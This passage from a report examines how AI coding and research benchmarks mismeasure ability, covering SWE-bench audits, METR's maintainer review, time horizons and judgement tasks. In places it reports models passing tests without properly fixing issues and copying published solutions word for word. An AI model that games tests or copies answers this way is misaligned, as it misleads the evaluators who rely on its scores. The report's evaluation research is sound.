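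In a comparison of one public case from each of three benchmarks, the grader checked less than the task required in all three. The OfficeQA Pro case requires an inflation-adjusted comparison of defence spending, using monthly figures from 1940 and 1953. The benchmark is presented as a test of reasoning grounded in documents, but the grader checks only the final number, so a model that remembered the answer would get the same mark as one that worked it out from the documents.

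The third benchmark, APEX-SWE, tests software engineering. In one task, the AI must write a script that uploads a given list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original list. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third uploaded a list with scrambled email addresses. All three passed every test. When the researchers added one check, the faulty scripts failed and the correct solution still passed.

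The researchers then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type, which involve connecting software services. The tests checked all the content determined by the source data in 12 tasks, some of it in ten, and none of it in three. In the other 13, a system could therefore alter unchecked content and still pass. One task is to archive customer support tickets. A script would pass all 14 tests for this task by uploading a file containing only column headings and reporting zero tickets archived, without ever contacting the ticket system.

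Two people coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25. The researchers reached most of the 13 verdicts by reading the test code and confirmed two by running faulty scripts. The audit shows that wrong work can pass, but not how often AI systems submit such work. A system that is trying to do the job would normally upload the file. Weak tests can only inflate scores, and the researchers did not estimate by how much.

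Unlike selection for tractability, incomplete checks are often easy to fix, as the upload task shows. But both problems arise because some answers are harder to check than others. Of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks, 11 ask for many records, while ten of the 12 with complete checks ask for a single record or value, which is much easier to compare with an answer key.

### SWE-bench: from real projects to 500 small fixes

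SWE-bench, released in 2023, was designed to move away from artificial programming puzzles. The AI has to fix problems that users reported in open-source software, working within each project's full code. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that the original set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.

According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an Epoch AI report, the benchmark's makers collected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, along with the issues they addressed. They kept only pull requests that the project's maintainers had merged and that changed the project's tests. The AI sees the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). The grader then runs tests that failed before the human fix, which should now pass, and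 tests that already passed, which should still pass.

SWE-bench's filters leave out changes that nobody wrote a test for and work that does not end in a merged change, such as deciding what to build or reviewing a colleague's code. In 2024, OpenAI filtered the tasks again because some had vague instructions or unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, or 29%, as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain note that this also removed issues without a clear scope that someone with more context might have solved.

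Most of the remaining tasks were small. The engineers judged that 39% would take someone familiar with the code under 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three tasks would take more than four hours. The human fixes in the under-15-minute group changed five lines of code on average. About 87% of the tasks were bug fixes, 9% were new features and 4% were reorganisations of existing code. The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to adjust all the estimates.

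The projects were also few and well known. Nearly half the tasks came from Django, a framework for building websites, and five projects supplied over 80% of them. Half the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. Models had almost certainly seen this code in training, whereas most programmers work on private code that no model has seen. Brand and Denain still thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that AI could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. That ability is useful but much narrower than software engineering.

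Scores rose quickly. Brand and Denain report 23% to 33% for GPT-4o, depending on the harness, and 62% to 70% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best score then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the instructions did not mention. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the AI could not have known, so a working solution failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for.

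That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the rest were sound and no system could pass the faulty ones, the highest possible score would have been about 84%, close to the existing record of 80.9%. This would explain much of the slowdown. Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the release notes of a later Django version, which described a feature that the tests required. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's page for *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

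Some tests were also too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that wrote stronger tests and ran them on patches from the 30 best submissions. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the old ones had accepted. Some of those rejections may be unfair, since stronger tests can also require unstated details. Whether a project's maintainers would accept the passing patches is a separate question that requires human review.

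### The case for tidying

Defenders of strict entry rules can point to these faults. A task whose tests reject correct answers doesn't measure ability, and removing it makes the score more accurate. Vague tasks aren't necessarily realistic, either. Bercovich describes authors who start with a task that AI can solve and delete parts of the instructions until the AI fails. Repairing such a task can change it from very hard to very easy.

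SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, supports this defence. Its public set has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, with instructions that people wrote for the benchmark. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported another audit. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

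Most of the faults made the test unfairly hard. Tests that checked too little, which inflate scores, were the main problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Yet a system that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the system that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests and lucky guesses could account for some of these passes. Copying was another source of passes. When the makers of a revised version tested one leading model with internet access, it copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those passes remained after they blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the code.

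*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents that revised version. Engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that automated audits had flagged, and the team repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89. They classified these 480 tasks by main defect, which could make correct solutions fail in 403 tasks, made the task too easy in 56, and fitted neither group in 21. The seven-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the effect on scores, because 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, and many of the defects they fixed may never have lowered a system's score. Still, the imbalance is in the same direction as in OpenAI's audit.

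On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% without internet access. Nearly all of the best systems' remaining failures on this benchmark had come from broken tasks. These tasks made AI look worse at well-defined programming than it was, and they hid some of its recent improvement by capping the score.

However, how the team repaired the tasks complicates the defence. In one task, the instructions said to use the name of an application's folder. Two systems reported "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test expected "Sample". The team repaired the task by adding an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. Most of the 119 repairs of this type added a short statement of something the tests already required. When the fault was in the tests, the team usually dropped the task.

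These changes are fair to the AI and correct the score on the tasks that remain, but they make those tasks less like ordinary programming. A programmer on that project could have asked a colleague about the name. An AI taking the benchmark has nobody to ask, so the benchmark's makers must either mark a reasonable answer wrong or put the missing information in the instructions. The information is missing because, as OpenAI explains, issues and pull requests come out of long exchanges between people and were never meant to be self-contained.

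### How AI does on the work left out

These audits support the first two steps of the argument fairly well, but not the third, that AI does worse on the work benchmarks leave out.

Wang and colleagues offer a little evidence on this, because they also collected records of AI agents attempting the benchmark tasks. As the argument predicts, agents did best on self-contained activities, such as processing information and producing output, and struggled to find information and coordinate with others, even on simpler tasks. But agents also handled relatively complex design work, where quality is often a matter of taste. All these results come from tasks already included in benchmarks, and hardly any tasks outside computing, business and office work had more than six steps. The evidence is therefore scarcest for the long and varied work that benchmarks neglect.

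## The same work scored by a program and by a person

Researchers can measure part of the level gap without writing new tasks. They score an AI's existing answers with the benchmark's own program and ask knowledgeable people to judge the same answers. The tasks and answers do not change, so any difference between the two scores comes from the scorer.

Comparing a program's score with a person's on the same work shows how much of a finished job the program fails to check. This isolates ease of scoring, which is only one part of tractability. The tasks are still tidy, so the comparison cannot show how AI does on messier ones. Software suits the method because open-source projects already have maintainers who routinely accept or reject other people's code.

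### Eighteen tasks and one model

METR compared the two kinds of scoring in August 2025, using 18 issues from its trial of experienced programmers that had taken people 1.3 hours each on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests that the human programmers had written, and its code passed those tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 points). METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial extra work.

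Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests, so the evidence about passing code is limited. One of the four had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. These faults were about as common among the attempts that failed the tests, so passing was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

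One task asked for a function that takes a slice out of a text without cutting an emoji in half. The AI's version worked as well as the human one, but it was longer, ignored an existing function that did part of the work, and added unnecessary checks on its inputs. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it mergeable. The average for the four passing attempts was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the tasks. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that code a maintainer would refuse can still contain a good deal of finished work.

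Four attempts are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if maintainers would accept half of all passing code, a random sample of four would contain no acceptable code about one time in 16. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, who compared the AI's code with the human version, and nobody measured how often they would have rejected code written by people.

### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

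METR dealt with most of these problems in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI had stopped using a month earlier. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The four reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

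METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other change, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. They knew some patches came from people, but not which ones. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI because every passing patch in the August study lacked adequate tests.

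Apart from a small side check, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected. On average, the share of issues with an acceptable patch was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share with a passing patch.

Part of that difference comes from the reviewers. METR had mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about.

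METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. METR's published gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives 34%, so the gap shrinks from 35 points to 24 (24.2 before rounding, with a standard error of 2.7).

That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, so the size of the gap is less certain than it suggests. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would make the gap about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end. The gap is still real, because for it to disappear, maintainers would have to reject about 60% of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

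Dividing by the human rate also assumes that the maintainers reject sound AI patches as often as sound human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. Either assumption could be wrong. A maintainer might recognise a human patch from the project's history and accept it for that reason, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large. If the maintainers accepted some bad AI patches, the gap would be too small.

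All three projects showed a gap, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so we can't tell whether pytest has stricter standards or a stricter reviewer. Even when METR loosened the rule to count any patch the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, scores were still roughly half those from the tests.

### Errors in the tests themselves

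Counting good patches that fail the tests would also narrow the gap, since METR treated every failing patch as a refusal. In its side check, maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. Correcting for that rate changed METR's results little. The finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found many overly strict tests. But OpenAI had picked tasks that its model kept failing, and METR had not picked its 31 patches at random. The true rate of wrongly rejected patches is probably somewhere between what the two checks suggest.

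Stronger tests could catch some of the bad patches, but they introduce errors of their own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) examined 90 AI patches for Django that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Sixty had failed a stronger set of tests and 30 had passed it. On review, eight of the 60 were correct. Seven of them had failed because the stronger test checked a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and the eighth because the test itself was broken. Three of the 30 patches that had passed both sets were wrong because each failed to handle an input that the official fix handled. Language models did much of this review, and the researchers checked the results.

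Neither set of tests can measure whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project.

### Why the maintainers refused

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or it worked but was badly written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. The number of acceptable patches hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but on many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patch failed the tests, the only fault in Claude Opus 4's patch was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

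For Opus 4, neither the tests nor the maintainers' verdicts fully measure progress. The number of passing patches rose from 51 to 60, while the number that maintainers would merge barely changed. Tests can exaggerate progress, but a person's yes-or-no verdict can miss the improvement from broken code to code that works but is untidy.

The tests also gave similar results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 61 passing patches for one and 63 for the other, although the maintainers clearly preferred the Claude model's code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model. That range seems to be from before the adjustment for human patches.

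### Whether the gap is growing

The evidence on growth is much weaker. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, which meant dropping GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For Sphinx and pytest, acceptance rose over 20 points a year more slowly than the test score, but for scikit-learn it rose 12.1 points a year faster (standard error 10.0).

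Even the 9.6 points may not mean that the AI's passing code was getting worse by the maintainers' standards. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing patches, about 58% on the averages above, a 28-point rise in test scores would have raised acceptance by only about 16 points, and the gap in points would have widened every year. The actual rise in acceptance was slightly larger, so the data fit a constant share at least as well as a falling one, though acceptance still rose by fewer points than test scores did.

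METR also converted the scores into time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each task takes a person.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

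For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon estimated from tests is about seven times the one estimated from maintainers' decisions. If that gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, the maintainers' horizon would be about 11 months behind. But the ratio in the table varies from two to about 20 with no steady direction, and by maintainers' decisions GPT-5 is level with a model from a year earlier. The estimates are fragile because nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified take a person less than an hour, so the curves are fitted to a narrow range of task lengths. Sevenfold is also probably too high, because METR appears to have used the maintainers' raw decisions, under which even the human patches would fail about a third of the time. METR was confident that the tests greatly overstate the level of the horizon but drew no conclusion about the trend, as its 95% interval for the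 difference in doubling times was about 160 months wide.

### One attempt without feedback

METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors revise their patches in response to the maintainer's comments. The human patches in the baseline were the final versions, after those revisions.

The benchmark score also comes from a single attempt, so the 24-point gap fairly measures how far the score overstates the share of attempts a maintainer would accept without changes. It is a poor measure of what the same model could do with a reviewer's help, because the gap could shrink a great deal after one round of comments.

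METR also did little to get better work from the models, and thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems with style and project rules. The August study gives some reason to doubt this. The AI was instructed to run the project's formatting checks and reread its changes before submitting, yet three of the four passing attempts still had such problems. However, the study used one early-2025 model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

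The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, which predate a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026. METR guesses that the older harness lowered both scores about equally, but did not test this. The issues were also old, and SWE-bench tasks are small. The human patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, against more than 500 in the August study. The 24-point gap was therefore measured on minor repairs to well-kept projects, and may not carry over to larger changes or to companies that care less about tidy code.

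### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the blind review with a 2026 model. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A patch that misses any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero. The instructions include the project's rules on testing and style, so models aren't penalized for breaking rules they were never given.

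In one task the AI has to route every warning message in a C++ program through a new logging function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the others straight to the error output. If someone later changes where the function sends its messages, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but no test of the program's current behaviour would have caught it, because what appears on the screen is the same.

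Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 on the hardest 100. That score comes from a later version of the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains gives zero to runs in which the model looked up the solution online. This change should have made high scores harder to get. The rise of about 20 points in four months suggests that models are quickly getting better at meeting maintainers' requirements, as well as at passing ordinary tests.

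FrontierCode is not a replication, though, because no maintainer reads the submitted patches. Software tests and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria, and another language model adjusts the tests when a sound solution uses different names. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in accuracy over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind. They also give no pass rate for the functional tests alone, so readers can't calculate a gap to compare with METR's 24 points.

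Those 40 hours per task went largely into turning a maintainer's judgement into a form a program can score. If Wei is right that whatever is easy to check is easy to train on, developers can now also train models on this part of code quality, and FrontierCode scores could rise faster than maintainers' opinions of the code.

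## Progress on checkable tasks and on judgement tasks

METR's review with maintainers measured a gap in performance levels but could not show whether it was growing. Finding out requires testing several generations of models on both checkable and judgement tasks and comparing the rates of improvement. METR's time horizons are among the longest records of progress on checkable tasks, and in November 2026 METR also published results on judgement tasks.

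### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

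Each model then attempts every task several times. METR (2026), in a March note on its statistical model, put the suite at about 230 tasks and the usual number of attempts at eight, each scored as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results that relates a model's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *L*. A standard way to write such a curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*L* / *H*)ᵇ).

*H* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *L* equals *H*. The exponent *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The two horizons grow at the same rate as long as *b* doesn't change from one model to the next, and METR finds very similar trends for both.

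Length explains only part of what makes a task hard for AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length evidently differ in some other way that strongly affects whether the model succeeds, so a suite with more tasks of the sort it always fails would have given it a shorter horizon.

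### Messier tasks in the first paper

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced METR's measure, lists some of the ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, which restricts the format of solutions and reduces the need for value judgements. No task involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. Witkin quotes this list in *Against the METR graph* and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

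AI agents also did worse on the messier tasks in the paper's collection, which supports step 3 of the argument (that AI does better on tractable tasks). All the tasks had passed METR's entry rules, which excluded the messiest work, so the full difference is probably larger.

This finding is about the level of performance, but Witkin's conclusion requires one about growth. In later work on other domains, METR found similar exponential growth in each domain but very different time horizons. The horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which is a delay of about two years at a doubling time of four months. These results only suggest that growth would also be similar on judgement tasks, because a change of domain is not the same as a change from checkable tasks to judgement tasks.

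Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of its peers. Most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they were uniformly faster or slower than other experts, every horizon would be wrong by the same factor, but the growth rate would still be right.

### Timing tasks that take days

That reassurance fails if the errors depend on a task's length, and METR has much poorer data on long tasks. In January, METR (2026) revised the suite and increased the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others. In May it warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

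Errors in estimated task lengths can distort the measured growth of time horizons as well as their level. Suppose models' time horizon rises from 5 hours to 20 in a year, which is two doublings, but people estimate that the 20-hour tasks take 40 hours. METR would then record three doublings, and a doubling time of four months instead of six.

The way METR uses measured times could instead understate the latest models' horizons. METR counts only the times of people who finished, and fewer people can finish a difficult two-day task than a one-hour task. The times for long tasks may therefore come from the strongest people, who are also fast, which would make the tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional.

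*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, shows how few tasks determine the result for a strong model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and on 94% of attempts at those that take 16 minutes to about an hour. These results give almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The post asks why METR doesn't simply pay for more long tasks.

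According to one reply, researchers had already spent several person-years on an incomplete set of human completion times for METR's two main sources of tasks. Building and timing tasks should get exponentially harder as the tasks get longer. Most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are also not fully self-contained, so a suite of longer tasks would be less valid as well as more expensive.

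Selection for tractability is a serious problem for estimates of how fast AI's task horizon is growing. Plenty of ordinary 20-minute tasks are self-contained, so a test maker can find them without straying far from normal work. Two-week tasks that are self-contained and can be marked by a program are unusual. If selection for tractability becomes stronger as tasks get longer, and AI is better at tractable tasks, the measured horizon will exceed the horizon on ordinary work by a growing margin as models improve. Benchmarks would then exaggerate growth even if AI were improving at the same pace on tidy and messy tasks of any given length.

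MirrorCode, a suite that METR built with Epoch AI, may be an example of a benchmark selected for tractability. In one of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. Rebuilding existing software suits a benchmark because a program can compare the two versions' outputs, but few engineers spend their time on this kind of work. A METR researcher replied to a critical post that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative than the existing tasks, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it while METR was still developing it.

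Measured growth also depends on which checkable tasks METR includes. In the January revision it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimated horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though some of that change comes from using a slightly different set of models. METR attributes the shift to a slightly different distribution of difficulty in the new tasks, and calls it a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. Since the doubling time fell by a fifth after a modest revision within one family of checkable tasks, it is unlikely to apply precisely to a very different family.

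### The November 2026 horizons

The update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and concentrates on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite. Because these times are estimates, the difficulties above apply to them too.

The two main figures Faisal relays, a time horizon of one working week for models including GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months, are consistent with METR's earlier results. If the horizon was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

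The figures are imprecise despite that agreement. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If the estimate for Astra had the same proportional uncertainty, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 21 to 91 hours. The uncertainty may well be greater, because so few people have been timed on week-long tasks.

The new doubling time of about 110 days is no sign that progress has sped up again. It lies within METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for models released since 2023, and it is longer than METR's 89-day estimate for models released since 2024. METR's first paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, not the four months that some press accounts, including Faisal's, attribute to its original plot. The pace has been faster since 2023.

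A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do half of what an employee does in a week. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, because they start out knowing nothing about the project. Someone who already knew the code would often finish much sooner, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate the time they would need.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

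For the judgement tasks, METR chose work that AI would have to do to automate AI research. One task asks a model to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR researchers score. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The arguments probably come from a dataset that METR had already used. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, one of its five tasks was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which draws on a published collection of rated conceptual arguments. Another was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The speedrun is open-ended because contestants may try almost anything, but training time can determine the winner. Open-endedness and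 the need for judgement are separate obstacles, and a model could overcome the first long before the second.

Rating arguments starts as a judgement task, because knowledgeable people had to decide how good each argument was. Once they have done so, a program can compare a model's ratings with theirs. As with FrontierCode, developers could then train on those ratings, and scores could rise without models getting much better at judging new kinds of argument.

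Evaluation design is harder to turn into a checkable task, partly because the standard keeps rising. A useful evaluation has to be difficult enough to separate current models, and MirrorCode shows that experts can fail to make one when models improve during development. An idea that METR staff would have welcomed in 2025 might be useless a year later. If models design better evaluations each year but the requirements also rise, ratings of those evaluations will understate the models' progress.

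It also matters what share of human proposals METR staff would call useful, just as the acceptance rate for human patches mattered in the study with maintainers. The press accounts don't give this baseline for evaluation design, but the comparison for philosophical arguments does include human scores.

### Whether judgement is improving as fast

At least two generations of models have attempted the evaluation-design task. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is the most direct evidence in the report on step 5 (that AI improves faster on tractable tasks), and it shows that models' judgement improved as well as their coding.

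This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The bar may be lower than usefulness, so that a design can be competent without being one METR would adopt. "Borderline" may also mean that raters disagreed. Either way, the improvement is from poor work to work of doubtful value.

Counting useful designs is a bad way to detect steady improvement. Suppose, using invented figures, that the quality of a model's designs is normally distributed and that each generation raises the average by one standard deviation.

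| Generation | Average quality relative to "useful" | Share of designs that are useful | Chance that none of 20 designs is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 standard deviations below | 0.1% | 97% |
| 2 | 2 standard deviations below | 2% | 63% |
| 3 | 1 standard deviation below | 16% | 3% |
| 4 | Equal | 50% | Almost zero |

The first two generations would probably both score zero, and an observer might conclude that models were making no progress. Two generations later, half the designs would be useful. Models that score zero today may therefore be improving quickly or not at all. Small samples add to the uncertainty, because even if raters found none of ten designs useful, the true share of useful designs could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

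The verbal ratings avoid this threshold but have no numerical scale, so nobody knows how many doublings separate "clearly below the bar" from "borderline above" it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon on checkable tasks grows about tenfold in a year. If ability on judgement tasks had doubled only every seven months, it would still have grown more than threefold in that time, and raters would surely have noticed the improvement. The ratings are therefore about as consistent with a growth gap of that size as with no gap.

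The ratings are also uncertain because a researcher's idea of a good evaluation can change in a year. Having the same people rate designs from old and new models together, without knowing which were which, would remove much of this uncertainty. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Engineering without an accepted result

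Research projects combine both kinds of task, so they can show which kind holds an agent back. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

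This fits the view that AI is further ahead in building things than in deciding what to build and what the results mean. However, the study covers only two projects, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with someone else's answer. Leading conferences also reject most papers written by people. The study is evidence that AI is better at building than at judging within a single project, but it provides little evidence about rates of progress because both models came out in 2026.

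### A delay or a missing ingredient

These results may mean that judgement improves at a similar pace to checkable skills, but later. The year's improvement in evaluation design supports this interpretation, as do the similar trends METR found across domains. If so, models a year or two from now will design evaluations as well as today's models write code.

The other reading is that judgement depends on something that training on checkable rewards does not supply. It may take six months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, which allows two rounds of feedback a year, and the outcome depends partly on luck. More computing power does little to shorten the wait. On this reading, AI would still gain some judgement, but more slowly than coding skill.

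The opinions of people who build AI give some support to each view. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports what OpenAI's researchers told the company. They consider AI worse than themselves at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people. Safety researchers and those who refine models after their initial training credited people with all the main ideas.

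The people who work on the initial training disagreed somewhat. They said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last long. These are opinions from people with a professional stake in their own judgement, but the reports of useful ideas from Codex still count against the strongest version of the second reading, in which AI contributes nothing to this part of research.

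Each reading may be right about different judgement tasks. Developers can turn judgement into training data when people can record their verdicts in advance, as with arguments or the quality of a patch, so models may catch up quickly on those tasks. There is much less data to train on when the verdict depends on events months later. METR's two tasks differ in this way, so progress on one would be weak evidence about the other.

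To compare several generations of models, researchers would also have to test them while they are still available. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A withdrawn model's old code can still be run against new tests, but METR cannot ask the model to design an evaluation.

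## Tests built from whole workplace projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on only two research projects. Since September 2025, several groups have built larger tests out of whole jobs, in which an AI must deliver something a client or an employer could use. Slower progress on these tests than on tidy benchmarks would support step 5 of the argument, that AI improves faster on tractable tasks, while equally fast progress would count against it.

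| Test | Makers | Tasks | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (September 2025) | OpenAI | 1,320 tasks that professionals wrote from their own work | 47.6% |
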